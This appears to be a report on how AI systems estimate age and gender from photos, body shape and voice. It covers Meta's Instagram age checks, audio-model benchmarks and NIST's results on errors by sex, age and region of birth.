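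Besides the visual scan, Meta's AI searches posts, comments, bios and captions for clues such as birthday celebrations and mentions of school grades. The company says the pictures are especially useful for accounts whose text reveals little. According to the original post, Meta combined the visual clues with text and "interactions". Fortune (2026) lists activity that Instagram's age checks use, including which posts people like or linger on, who their friends are and when they log in. Someone who is offline during school hours, for example, is probably of school age.

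If Meta concludes that an account may belong to a child under 13, it deactivates the account, then deletes it unless the user proves their age. Meta runs the visual scan only in certain countries, which it doesn't name in the post.

Meta has a separate system for users aged 13 to 17 who have entered an adult birthday. It looks for similar clues in profiles and moves these users into Teen Accounts, which limit who can contact them and what they see. On 9 November Meta announced that it would extend this system to Instagram worldwide (Daily Pioneer, *Meta expands AI age checks on Instagram to identify teenagers worldwide*, 2026). Meta had promised stronger age checks in an August settlement with US states.

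Meta published no accuracy figures with the May announcement. eWeek's *Meta Launches AI Age Checks for Teens Without Accuracy Data* (2026) says Meta did not disclose how often the system flags people wrongly, how many children it misses, whether its errors differ between groups, or whether a person reviews a case before Meta restricts the account. Meta said that using AI to assess users' reports of underage accounts was more accurate than human review alone, but gave no numbers for that either.

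Even a perfect estimate of the age of the person in a photo may not give the account holder's age. Parents post pictures of their children, and children use their parents' accounts. eWeek cites a finding by Australia's online safety regulator that 54% of 8- to 12-year-olds on social media there used an account belonging to a parent or carer. Text posted with a picture can help, since "my daughter turns nine" suggests that a parent is posting and "I'm nine today" suggests that the child is. The scan also can't help with accounts that show no one. A 14-year-old in Germany made this point in DW's *How Meta wants to profile 13-year-olds on Insta, Facebook* (2026), saying that many users keep their accounts anonymous.

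### Is it facial recognition?

Meta says in its post that "this is not facial recognition", since the AI doesn't identify the person in the picture, and that is a fair use of the term.

Critics reply that the system still analyses people's bodies. Biometric Update's *Meta uses AI profiling to infer user age, enforce teen restrictions* argues that Meta presents age verification as unsafe because it involves collecting biometric data, but then collects such data itself. Andy Przybylski, who studies technology and behaviour at Oxford, told DW that the result would be "a list of verified advertising targets".

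On 31 July Meta corrected its post, removing the phrase about height and bone structure. Meta now states that the AI "does not use biometric data" and has learned "general visual patterns" that suggest a picture shows someone underage. Meta called this a clarification and announced no change to the system, so the software probably works as it did in May. Whether such data count as biometric depends on the legal definition.

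The change of wording makes little technical difference. A photo shows only outward signs of bones, such as limb length or jaw shape. A network trained to recognise children under 13 would almost certainly learn to use these features, whether or not its developers had named them, because they are among the clearest differences between a child and an adult.

It is also unclear what pictures Meta trained the system on. A spokesperson told DW that Meta does not currently use data from children under 13 to train its AI, but a network needs examples of young children to learn what they look like. The statement may refer only to data from children's own accounts, in which case Meta could still use pictures of children that adults post or that come from outside sources.

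### Why height and build mislead

Children of the same age vary widely in height. A typical 12-year-old is about 150 cm tall, and the standard deviation at that age is about 7 cm. About two thirds of 12-year-olds are between 143 cm, a typical height at 11, and 157 cm, a typical height at 13. A child of 157 cm could be a very tall 11-year-old or a fairly short 15-year-old. Estimating age from height, even when height is measured exactly, would often put a child on the wrong side of an age limit of 13.

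Girls usually start their growth spurt about two years before boys, so the same body can suggest different ages for a girl and a boy. Average height also differs between populations, because of nutrition as well as ancestry. A system trained mostly on people from tall populations would tend to underestimate the ages of people from shorter ones.

Some disabilities affect these cues. Adults with achondroplasia, the most common form of dwarfism, are typically about 130 cm tall, the height of an eight- or nine-year-old. Their heads are also large relative to their height, as children's are. A system that relied on height and proportion could mistake them for children. Wheelchair users are seated, so their height is difficult to judge from the objects around them.

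There is little direct evidence of how large the resulting errors are. Kuprashevich and Tolstykh report body-only errors by age but not by ancestry or disability. They found that body-only estimates depend heavily on who was in the training pictures. When they trained MiVOLO on celebrities instead of their own varied collection, its body-only MAE on LAGENDA rose 42%, from 7.41 years to 10.52, while its face-only error rose 32%. eWeek offers NIST's 2024 evaluation as the nearest independent evidence. That evaluation found that accuracy varied with sex and country of birth, but the software NIST tests estimates age from faces.

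A rough calculation shows how often such errors could put a 15-year-old below 13. On LAGENDA, the improved MiVOLO's body-only estimates had an average error of 24.6% of (age + 1). For a 15-year-old, that would be 0.246 × 16, or about 3.9 years. If the errors are unbiased and follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 4.9 years, and 34% of 15-year-olds would get an estimate below 13 from one picture. With the face visible as well, the average error was 12.1%, and the share would be 20%. The true shares could be higher or lower, because percentage errors vary with age and because Meta's system is different and also uses text.

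Many pictures of the same person would make the estimate more reliable, because errors from pose or lighting partly cancel out. Errors from the person's build would remain, since a boy who is small for his age looks small in every picture.

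## Age and gender from the voice

Software can also estimate age and gender from a recording of someone speaking. Audio-language models usually get an adult's gender right when the recording is long and clear, but they are poor at judging age.

### What a voice contains

The vocal folds, two bands of tissue in the throat, vibrate as air passes between them. The number of vibrations per second, measured in hertz (Hz), is the fundamental frequency, which listeners hear as pitch. The throat and mouth, or vocal tract, then strengthen some frequencies more than others. Phoneticians call these resonances formants. Speakers shift them with the tongue to make different vowels, but *Rethinking the frequency code* explains that they also depend on the size of the vocal tract.

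At puberty, boys' vocal folds and vocal tracts grow much more than girls'. According to *Spontaneous Voice Gender Imitation Abilities in Adult Speakers*, men's vocal folds are about 16 mm long and vibrate about 120 times a second, while women's are about 10 mm long and vibrate about 200 times a second. Men's vocal tracts are about 18 cm long and women's about 15 cm. Pitch and formants together account for 98.8% of the difference people hear between male and female voices.

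A simple model treats the vocal tract as a tube that is closed at one end. If L is its length and c is the speed of sound, its resonances are at

Fₙ = (2n − 1) × c / 4L

If the speed of sound is 350 metres a second, an 18 cm tube resonates at about 490, 1,460 and 2,430 Hz, and a 15 cm tube at about 580, 1,750 and 2,920 Hz. Every resonance of the shorter tube is 20% higher. A man who raises his pitch doesn't shorten his vocal tract much, so he may still sound like a man.

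Pitch alone is a less reliable guide to gender than the averages suggest. *The siren song of vocal fundamental frequency for romantic relationships* gives typical speaking ranges of 75 to 150 Hz for men and 150 to 300 Hz for women, but measurements of real speakers overlap much more. In *Assessment of Two Audio-Recording Methods for Remote Collection of Vocal Biomarkers*, which is about detecting harm from smoking, women reading aloud averaged 189 Hz and men 123 Hz, with standard deviations of 29 and 28 Hz. If pitch follows a bell curve in each group, software that used the midpoint between the averages as its cutoff would misclassify about one person in eight. In phone interviews, the averages were closer (171 and 133 Hz) and the spread was wider, so the same method would misclassify nearly one in three.

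Age affects the voice too, but less predictably. Small children have short vocal folds and short vocal tracts, so their pitch and formants are high. In adulthood, women's average pitch falls, while men's falls at first and later rises, with the largest changes between 50 and 60. Older people tend to speak more slowly and less steadily, though speaking rate also depends on mood and language.

Finally, a speaker's words can be evidence of age and gender. Someone who mentions their grandchildren is probably not 20, and the Spanish word for "tired" is "cansada" when a woman describes herself and "cansado" when a man does. Most topics are much weaker evidence than these examples, but a model may still rely on them.

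### How a model receives the voice

An audio-language model processes a recording much as a VLM processes a picture. An encoder turns the sound into lists of numbers, which a connecting layer passes to the language model, so pitch and formants can affect the answer directly.

Many voice products instead use a cascade, in which speech-recognition software transcribes the speech and passes only the transcript to a language model. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) points out that this removes everything except the words. The language model can still infer age or gender from words like "my grandchildren" or "cansada", but not from pitch, formants or speaking rate.

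In *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, Mangla (2026) tested what difference this makes to automated phone agents. In one of the 183 scenarios, a caller says, "Put fifty on the home side for tomorrow, usual account." If the voice is a child's, the agent should suspend the bet and check the caller's age, but nothing in a transcript would prompt it to. When a sound called for a protective step, the cascade carried out the routine request 58% of the time, compared with 41% for the 28 systems that received the audio, so access to the sound helped only somewhat. Only about ten of the calls depended on the speaker's age, and most of the others involved emotion, a second voice or background noise.

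One explanation is that models contain information about the voice that they don't use. In *Heard but Not Heeded*, Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026) recorded four models' activations while playing them the same sentences spoken in seven styles, such as whispering and laughing. A simple classifier trained on the encoder's activations identified the style correctly 82% to 85% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. When three of the models were asked to describe the tone in words, they were right only 20% to 54% of the time. The fourth, Whisper, can only transcribe, but its encoder also contained information about the style. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) likewise found that two speech models made little use of the acoustic information available to them. Neither experiment tested age or gender, but models could also fail to use information about those.

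### How accurate the guesses are

Elobaid asked the four models from the picture tests to estimate speakers' age and gender from recordings. The longer recordings came from the second Casual Conversations dataset, in which people read aloud from a Dostoevsky novel or answered questions. The shorter ones, of 1 to 15 seconds, came from Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers. The same five-year rule applied to ages.

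| Model | Gender, long clips | Gender, short clips | Age, long clips | Age, short clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 87.5% | 36.0% | 26.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 Omni | 91.5% | 88.7% | 30.6% | 43.8% |
| Gemma 3n | 80.9% | 37.9% | 36.4% | 23.6% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 55.5% | 21.9% | 25.6% | 19.4% |

On pictures from the same collection as the long clips, the same models' age estimates were within five years of the true age 43% to 63% of the time.

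Phi and Gemma made most of their gender errors on men. Phi correctly identified 1.7% of the men in the long clips and none in the short ones, and Gemma labeled 72% of the men in the short clips female. Phi also did not answer for more than a third of the short clips. Elobaid counts these as errors, so Phi's score on the short clips is worse than guessing.

As with pictures, the age answers clustered around a few numbers, mostly near 30. On the long clips, Qwen was right for fewer than 2% of people aged 40 or over. Gemini's most common answers differed between the short and long clips. On the short clips, it answered 35 for nearly half the people in every age group, so it scored 90% on people in their thirties and zero on people over 50. On the long clips, more than half of its answers were between 18 and 29, and it scored 95% on that group and 10% to 26% on the others. The two collections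 have different speakers, but a model relying mainly on the voice would not answer 35 for nearly half of every age group.

Most of these age scores are not much better than the roughly 25% a program would get by answering 35 every time, if the four age groups were the same size. Elobaid's overall scores for the short clips are also uncertain, because Gemini's results for the four groups average 37%, not the reported 26%.

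Age was also the harder task in other tests. *SEA-SpeechBench* (2026) tested 13 models on identifying age groups in English and Tamil recordings, and they scored between 10% and 43% on a measure that gives each group equal weight. *Hearing Health in Home Healthcare* (2025) reported better results for age. GPT-4o-audio's answers largely matched the speakers' true ages, but the model only had to choose among broad categories such as "middle-aged". It got the speaker's gender right 86% of the time.

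Specialised software still identifies gender from the voice better than general models do. *MERaLiON-GR* (2026) describes a gender recogniser for English and Southeast Asian languages that consistently outperformed a general audio-language model. The general model improved on every dataset tested when the developers gave it the recogniser's answer along with the recording.

### When the words and the voice disagree

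When people read aloud from the same novel, their words give a model no clue to their gender. In ordinary conversation, the topic may suggest one gender and the voice another. In *Voice or Stereotype?*, Liu, Mitra and colleagues (2026) tested whether speech-to-speech models follow the topic or the voice. These models take in speech and answer in speech, and companies use them for dubbing, translation and voice assistants.

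Liu and colleagues had a language model write first-person passages on topics that people associate with men, with women or with neither, using no words that revealed the speaker's gender. Synthetic male and female voices read every passage in English, Spanish and Mandarin, which gave 180 recordings. Two separate gender classifiers confirmed that each voice sounded as intended, whatever the topic. The researchers played the recordings to five models and asked each whether the speaker sounded like a man or a woman. The table shows how often the answer was wrong.

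| Model | Topic matches voice | Neutral topic | Topic clashes, English | Topic clashes, Spanish | Topic clashes, Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-audio | 2% | 29% | 100% | 85% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Live | 0% | 3% | 20% | 55% | 50% |
| GLM-4-Voice | 36% | 48% | 55% | 44% | 75% |
| Kimi-Audio | 0% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 55% |
| Step-Audio-2-mini | 3% | 27% | 50% | 20% | 20% |

GPT-4o-audio mostly inferred gender from the topic. In English, it classified every man who talked about a stereotypically feminine subject as a woman, and every woman who talked about a stereotypically masculine one as a man. When topic and voice clashed, Kimi-Audio made no errors in English or Spanish, and Gemini was right about four in five English speakers. These figures, from Liu and colleagues, are more mixed than their conclusion that every model decides from the content and not the voice.

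Overall, every model was more likely to answer "female" when the topic was more feminine. Liu and colleagues measured this effect with an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of that answer rise when the topic moves one step, from masculine to neutral or from neutral to feminine. The ratio ranged from 1.7 for GLM-4-Voice to 24 for Gemini. GPT-4o-audio's ratio of 22 would raise a 10% chance of calling a speaker female to 71% in one step. Gemini had the highest ratio but made far fewer errors than GPT-4o-audio, so a high ratio doesn't mean that a model is often wrong.

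The same thing happened when the researchers asked for a one-sentence summary that had to call the speaker "he" or "she". GPT-4o-audio's summaries used "she" for 8% of speakers discussing masculine topics and 52% of those discussing feminine ones, although half the voices in each group were female.

A test that only measures the sound of a model's reply would miss this bias, even in a model that calls men women. Most speech-to-speech models always answer in the same voice, so the reply can't sound more feminine after a feminine topic. Liu and colleagues asked the models to repeat or reword the passages and found no reliable change in the output voice. That result was guaranteed for the three models whose software can produce only one voice.

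The experiment used only one male and one female voice per language. It also used passages chosen for their strong stereotypes, so errors are probably less common on ordinary speech. Models newer than GPT-4o-audio and Gemini 2.5 may also do better.

### Which sounds decide grammatical gender

Translation can require a system to choose a gender for the speaker, even when nobody asks it to. "I have become a student" doesn't show the speaker's gender in English, but in Italian "become" has to be "diventata" (feminine) or "diventato" (masculine). In *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) studied how models that translate English speech into Spanish, French and Italian make this choice. The more accurate of the two designs they tested chose the correct form for 77% to 81% of the words that should have been feminine and 91% to 94% of those that should have been masculine.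 The other design got fewer than half of the feminine words right.

To find which sounds mattered, the researchers used spectrograms, which show how much energy a recording has at each frequency and moment. They hid small regions at random and measured how much hiding each one changed the model's preference between the two forms. They then hid the most important regions together. In 37% to 47% of cases, hiding at most a fifth of the important regions switched the gender of the form the model produced, which showed that those sounds had caused the original choice.

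Conti and colleagues found that the range of the first two formants was more important to how these models infer gender than the pitch range, which earlier researchers had assumed was decisive. Pitch probably contributed as well. Changing only the pitch of a recording would therefore not reliably hide the speaker's gender from these models.

In the more accurate design, the word "I" scored highest for importance in 36% to 46% of the cases where the gender switched, even though speakers of any gender use the same word. The model seems to use "I" to link a word such as "become" to the speaker, and then uses the sound of the speaker's voice.

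Without a strong cue from the voice, the models tended to choose the masculine form, which made up about 70% of the uses of these words in the training data. With the sound removed, the more accurate design gave the masculine form an average probability of 74% to 81%. Hiding important sounds also switched 61% of its feminine choices in Spanish but only 19% of its masculine ones, which suggests that it chose the masculine by default and needed cues from a woman's voice to choose the feminine. The model is therefore likely to translate a woman's speech with masculine forms when it can't clearly identify her gender from her voice.

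These were small models trained on a single public dataset, so Conti and colleagues could compare the models' choices with the training data. They did not test audio-language models, which may work differently.

### Voices outside the expected range

Boys and girls speak at a similar pitch until about the age of 12, according to *Development of voice perception is dissociated across gender cues in school-age children*. Their formants differ slightly, and *Effect of Formant Frequency Spacing on Perceived Gender in Pre-Pubertal Children's Voices* reports that adults can identify gender from the voices of children as young as four. Software that relies heavily on pitch would tend to mistake boys for girls or women.

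For an age check, a model's more basic task is to tell a child from an adult. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models on sorting voices as child or adult, and separately as young or elderly. The table shows the share of each group that the models labelled correctly.

| Model | Child | Adult | Young | Elderly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 100% | 4% | 100% | 0% |
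| Audio Flamingo Next | 92% | 50% | 30% | 86% |
| DeSTA2.5 | 12% | 99% | 94% | 11% |
| MOSS-Audio | 100% | 49% | 58% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 85% | 79% | 93% | 28% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 99% | 75% | 75% | 88% |
| Step-Audio 2 | 93% | 32% | 92% | 30% |
| Voxtral | 14% | 92% | 86% | 13% |

A score near 100% for one age group means little if the score for the other is near zero. Audio Flamingo 3 answered "child" and "young" for almost every voice, while Voxtral and DeSTA2.5 mistook most children for adults. Qwen3-Omni was the most balanced, though it still labelled a quarter of the adults as children. It did much better than its predecessor on elderly voices, so newer models may be improving. The child-or-adult test used only eight synthetic voices, and the young-or-elderly test used only male ones, so these scores could be quite different on recordings of real people.

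Results are poor for older speakers in both this test and Elobaid's. Ageing brings men's and women's pitch closer together, which could also make gender harder to judge, but neither evaluation reports gender accuracy by age.

Trans people's voices vary widely, partly because hormones affect some voices more than others. Testosterone thickens the vocal folds and lowers the voice, so many trans men sound more masculine after taking it. Oestrogen doesn't reverse the voice changes of male puberty. In *Acoustic Measures of Brazilian Transgender Women's Voices*, trans women who had taken hormones for an average of four and a half years still had a significantly lower pitch than other women. Voice training can raise pitch and formants.

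Rosi and McGettigan (2025), in *Voice gender diversity*, reviewed 45 studies of trans and non-binary people's voices. Listeners often heard these voices as falling between male and female, or as not matching the speaker's gender. Pitch best predicted how they judged a voice, though formants mattered more in one study of deliberately ambiguous synthetic voices. If translation software gives formants more weight than people do, as Conti and colleagues' models might, it could translate a trans woman's speech with masculine grammar even if she has raised her pitch and people hear her as a woman.

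None of the model evaluations described here reports results for trans speakers, so the models' error rates for them are unknown. Pitch gives little basis for sorting non-binary speakers into men and women. In the smoking study, their pitch when reading aloud averaged 157 Hz, almost exactly halfway between the men's and women's averages, and varied much more from person to person than among men or women.

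*Beyond the binary* (2024), a review of 107 papers on gender in speech technology, argues that speech systems assign a gender to a speaker rather than recognise one. It warns that training them on data without trans and non-binary people will cause predictable harm when those people use them. The harm may be a wrong pronoun in a caption or summary. Researchers are also testing whether a speaker's voice changes the job or salary a model suggests.

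## Whose age is misjudged, and whose gender

An estimator with a good overall score can still be inaccurate for women, older people, or people born in a particular part of the world. It can also judge most of a group too old or too young, which an average error doesn't show.

### Scattered and systematic errors

Errors are scattered when some guesses are too high and others too low by similar amounts, and systematic when most guesses for a group are wrong in the same direction. Suppose a website admits anyone whose estimated age is 18 or over, and four 17-year-olds from each of two groups try to get in.

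| Group | Estimated ages | MAE | Average error with sign | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14, 16, 18, 20 | 2 years | 0 | 2 of 4 |
| B | 18, 18, 20, 20 | 2 years | +2 years | 4 of 4 |

The MAE is the same, but the website admits twice as many minors from group B. Squaring the errors makes it possible to separate the two kinds:

mean squared error = (average error with sign)² + variance

For group A this is 0² + 5 = 5, and for group B it is 2² + 1 = 5. A developer who knew about the problem could subtract two years from every estimate for group B, which would halve the group's MAE and reduce the number admitted to two. Shifting group A's estimates up or down would not make them more accurate.

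Real algorithms differ in the same way. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of NIST's continuing test of age estimators. On the same visa photographs, an algorithm from the Czech Technical University in Prague had an MAE of 4.18 years and one from the company Viante.AI had 4.17. On average, the Czech algorithm overestimated age by 0.01 years and Viante's by 3.20 years. On another set of photographs, Viante's algorithm judged 37% of 17-year-olds to be 25 or older, against 15% for the Czech one. Part of this difference is because Viante's algorithm was less accurate overall for young people in that set.

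### How NIST runs its test

In its first evaluation, NIST tested software from five companies and one university (Ngan and Grother, 2014). It reopened the test in 2023 and has kept it open since. Developers submit finished software free of charge, and NIST runs it on photographs from US government records. By August 2025, NIST had published results for 33 algorithms.

| Photographs | Number | Where officials took them | Quality |
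|---|---|---|---|
| Visa | 6.2 million | US consulates in Mexico | Small, and some are photographs of printed photographs |
| Mugshots | 1.5 million | US police stations, after an arrest | Mostly sharp and well lit |
| Application | 1.1 million | US immigration offices | Uniform background, no glasses |
| Border | 2.7 million | US border crossings, by webcam | Often tilted or underexposed |

The true ages come from recorded birth dates, although the mugshots have only the year of birth. NIST reports the mean absolute error, as well as the false positive rate at several thresholds. When the legal age is 18, a common threshold is 25, which leaves a margin for error.

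The lowest mean absolute error (MAE) on the visa photographs fell from 4.27 years in 2014 to 3.1 in May 2024 and, with an algorithm from Regula, to 2.58 in August 2025. But even the best newer algorithms came closer to the true age than the best 2014 algorithm on only about two thirds of the photographs.

### Sex and age

Most algorithms estimate women's ages less accurately than men's. The table gives the MAE in years for four algorithms on the application photographs.

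| Developer | Women 18–30 | Men 18–30 | Women 31–50 | Men 31–50 | Women 51–80 | Men 51–80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regula | 2.6 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Idemia | 3.2 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Cognitec | 3.0 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Youverse | 3.7 | 3.3 | 7.3 | 4.8 | 12.3 | 9.7 |

Among people aged 18 to 30, 28 of the 33 algorithms made larger errors for women. Errors also tend to grow with age, but by very different amounts depending on the algorithm. Youverse's algorithm was nearly as accurate as the others for young adults, but its mean absolute error for older women was more than 12 years. A developer that sells age checks may have little reason to improve estimates for people in their sixties.

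These differences become much larger in an age check. Of the 33 algorithms, 30 passed a larger share of girls aged 14 to 17 than of boys the same age when the threshold was 25. The newest algorithm from Yoti, a British company, had a mean absolute error about twice as large for these girls as for the boys (3.1 years versus 1.6), but it passed seven times the share of girls (5.6% versus 0.8%).

A 17-year-old passes the check only if the algorithm overestimates their age by at least eight years, so the result depends on rare large errors. If the errors follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of four years, 2.3% of 17-year-olds will pass. If the algorithm judges a group two years too old on average, with the same spread, 6.7% of that group's 17-year-olds will pass, almost three times the share.

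### Region of birth

NIST uses country of birth as a rough stand-in for ethnicity. It groups 34 countries into six regions and leaves out countries such as the United States, Britain and France, where many people have ancestors from other continents. The regional tables therefore omit people born in Latin America, the Middle East or Western Europe. The next table shows the share of 17-year-olds whom two algorithms judged to be 25 or older from the application photographs.

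| Region of birth | Cognitec, girls | Cognitec, boys | Dermalog, girls | Dermalog, boys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Africa | 8% | 0.6% | 11% | 7% |
| West Africa | 9% | 4% | 14% | 5% |
| Eastern Europe | 0.6% | 0% | 31% | 6% |
| East Asia | 1.5% | 1% | 29% | 5% |
| South-East Asia | 2% | 2% | 30% | 8% |
| South Asia | 3% | 1.4% | 26% | 9% |

Cognitec's algorithm did worst on girls born in Africa and almost never passed girls from Eastern Europe. Dermalog's did the reverse, passing nearly a third of the Eastern European girls. Because the samples are small, most of the larger figures could be off by three to five percentage points, but the difference between the two algorithms is far bigger than that.

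NIST summarises such differences with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. For M groups with error rates x₁ to x_M and an average rate of μ, it is

G = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all ordered pairs of groups) / (2M(M − 1)μ)

If three groups have false positive rates of 1%, 2% and 6%, the differences between them add up to 20 percentage points when each pair is counted in both directions, and the coefficient is 20 / (2 × 3 × 2 × 3) = 0.56. With rates of 11%, 12% and 16%, the differences are the same, but the coefficient is only 0.13 because the average rate is 13% instead of 3%.

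A very bad algorithm can therefore score well on equality. One from the Chinese company Hangzhuo AIlu had a coefficient of 0.15 for 17-year-old boys, among the best results, but passed between 34% and 68% of them depending on the region. An Idemia algorithm had the worst coefficient, 0.75, but passed no more than 3% in any region.

Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that average errors and differences between groups were falling among the algorithms NIST added in May 2026. Innovatrics, a Slovak company, had reduced its MAE for East African men and women to below 3.5 years. Dermalog's new version had the lowest overall false positive rate, 1.7%, at a threshold of 25, so the weakness in the table may not have lasted.

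### Picture quality

The application and border photographs show people from the same populations, so comparing them gives an idea of how much the photograph affects the result. Yoti's newest algorithm passed 0.8% of boys aged 14 to 17 on the application photographs and 7.7% on the border ones. For girls, the share rose from 5.6% to 19.7%. The shares for one of Idemia's algorithms hardly changed, rising from 0.2% to 0.5% for boys and from 0.9% to 1.3% for girls.

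Poor pictures can also change which group is misjudged more often. Youverse's algorithm passed 5.1% of girls and 2.6% of boys on the application photographs, but 14.3% of girls and 24.8% of boys on the border photographs. A fairness test on good photographs may therefore not predict who will be misjudged on bad ones.

Algorithms can consistently misjudge a particular person's age. The artist Noah Kalina has photographed himself every day since 2000, holding the camera the same way each time, and NIST ran the algorithms on 1,991 of these pictures. All six algorithms in the first round overestimated his age in nearly every picture, typically by about five years, an error that averaging the estimates would not remove. The estimates also varied from day to day, by about one to three years on average depending on the algorithm.

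### Why the rankings change

No algorithm is best at everything. In the February 2026 results, a new algorithm from the US company ROC had the lowest mean absolute error for women born in South Asia (2.5 years) and for women (2.9) and men (2.5) born in West Africa, according to Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*. But it ranked 12th and 13th for the two sexes in East Asia, and its false positive rate ranked 15th for ages 8 to 12 and 25th for ages 17 to 22.

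MAE and false positive rates can rank algorithms differently because they depend on different errors. An algorithm that guesses slightly too young will have a higher MAE than one with the same scatter whose guesses are centred on the true age. It will pass fewer minors but turn away more adults. At a threshold of 25, one of Idemia's algorithms turned away 14% of adults, while Viante's, which guesses too old, turned away 3.6%. A shop that wants few complaints and a regulator that wants few mistakes with children would rank these two differently.

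Error rates also depend on the ages of the people tested. At the same threshold, Regula's algorithm judged 0.1% of 14-year-olds to be 25 or older, but 2.4% of 17-year-olds. A test with many 14-year-olds would make any system look more accurate than it would be at the door of a bar, where most minors trying to get in are probably close to 18. *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case* (Singal, 2026) also lists image resolution among the factors that change how algorithms rank. In January 2026 NIST began to report the MAE by the distance in pixels between a person's pupils. Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance* reports that Yoti led this new table, while Regula led the one by region.

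### General models

VLMs are harder to assess by demographic group. Sajib and colleagues warn that accuracy differs between groups, but they publish scores only for whole datasets. NIST's results up to August 2025 include none of the companies behind the best-known VLMs, so there is no direct comparison on the government photographs.

The best specialised estimators seem to be more even across age groups than VLMs. The best VLMs in Ren and colleagues' test were much less accurate for young children and people over 65 than for young adults. Regula's algorithm had an MAE between 2.3 and 3.2 years for every adult group in the table above. For babies under one, the most accurate algorithm in NIST's test was off by 0.34 years, or about four months. Some of this advantage may come from the different test pictures, since official photographs are easier to judge than those on the web. The evidence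 doesn't show whether VLMs are more or less even across races than specialised estimators.

### Gender Shades and what followed

The best-known finding about unequal errors comes from *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial gender classifiers on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. They sorted the people by skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to describe how easily skin burns. The table shows the share of people each classifier misclassified.

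| Classifier | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Microsoft's classifier was right for about 94% of people overall but wrong for one in five darker-skinned women. Separate error rates for women and for darker-skinned people would still have understated the problem, because the errors were concentrated among darker-skinned women.

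A follow-up audit in 2019 found that all three companies had improved. The error rate for darker-skinned women had dropped to 1.5% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Face++ and 17% for IBM. Amazon's classifier, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31% of these women. The companies that researchers had named publicly did better than Amazon, although the two audits can't prove that publicity was the reason.

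The current situation is less clear. Overall scores in Elobaid's gender tests on pictures were mostly high, but a model that is right 97% of the time could still be wrong for 30% of a group that makes up a tenth of the test. NIST publishes new age estimation results every few weeks, but its only report on gender classification dates from 2015.

NIST doesn't sort its results by skin type. Hanaoka and colleagues argue that the Fitzpatrick scale measures sensitivity to the sun, that skin colour in a photograph depends on the lighting and the camera, and that skin tone is one of many features a network can use. These are good reasons not to guess skin type from a picture, but weaker reasons not to measure the effect of skin tone when people can report it or someone can measure it in person.

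### Causes

One explanation is that estimators are trained on fewer examples of some groups than of others, so they learn less about how those groups' faces age. The difference between Cognitec's and Dermalog's results supports this explanation. Both algorithms processed the same photographs, so if West African girls' faces were simply harder to judge, both should have done worst on them. The different patterns more likely come from the developers' different data and training choices.

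Training data may not explain why nearly all the algorithms do worse on women. NIST observed the same pattern in 2014 and says the reasons are unknown. One possible reason is make-up. Adult women wear it more often than girls do, so a network may learn to treat it as a sign of adulthood. It can also hide the fine lines that distinguish a woman of 30 from one of 45. Hanaoka and colleagues did not measure the effect of make-up.

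Adults' faces age at different speeds, and the differences accumulate. This probably explains much of why age estimates are less accurate for older people. Balanced training data could reduce that error but not remove it. Some groups may also show the usual signs of adulthood earlier or later on average, in which case an estimator trained on one group would systematically misjudge ages in another.

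**Lighting and cameras.** Dark skin reflects less light, so a camera set for lighter faces underexposes it and loses more of its fine detail. But skin colour does not seem to be the main cause of the errors in gender. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* reports that changing only the skin type in a photograph had little effect on the classifier's answer, and points instead to differences in the shape of the lips, eyes and cheeks. That is again what one would expect from a network trained on few images of African women.

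Smiling creates lines around the eyes that resemble wrinkles. In 2022, Ganel, Sofer and Goodale found that both people and a large sample of AI systems judged smiling faces to be older than neutral ones, and that the AI systems overestimated more. The AI systems were also less accurate overall, and their accuracy fell more sharply than people's did for older faces, smiling faces and women's faces. This conflicts with the older test on family snapshots, in which the best algorithm beat ten volunteers, but the two studies used different pictures and software, and age estimators have improved since 2022.

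**Labels.** Networks trained on apparent ages learn to reproduce people's guesses, including their mistakes. If the workers who label a dataset overestimate the ages of smiling people, a network trained on their labels will learn to do the same. In the 2022 experiment, humans and AI made similar mistakes, which fits this explanation. But Ganel and colleagues think the visual cues themselves cause most of the bias. A network trained on recorded ages could also mistake smile lines for wrinkles if it saw too few smiling young people. Testing a system on apparent ages would hide the problem, because the labels would contain the same bias.

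### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to train on more pictures of the groups that a system misjudges. Kärkkäinen and Joo found that a network trained on FairFace, their race-balanced dataset, performed more consistently across races than networks trained on other datasets. Building such a dataset means collecting many more pictures of people from minorities. Most of FairFace's pictures had been posted online for other reasons.

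NIST's results show how quickly a developer can reduce errors for a particular group. In October 2023 an algorithm from the Lithuanian company Neurotechnology judged 76% of 17-year-old boys from East Africa and 84% of those from West Africa to be 25 or older. The July 2024 version reduced these shares to 12% and 10%. The share for East Asian boys stayed almost the same, at 37%. The new version also turned away 14% of adults at that threshold, up from 11%. NIST doesn't know what the company changed, so it can't tell which method worked.

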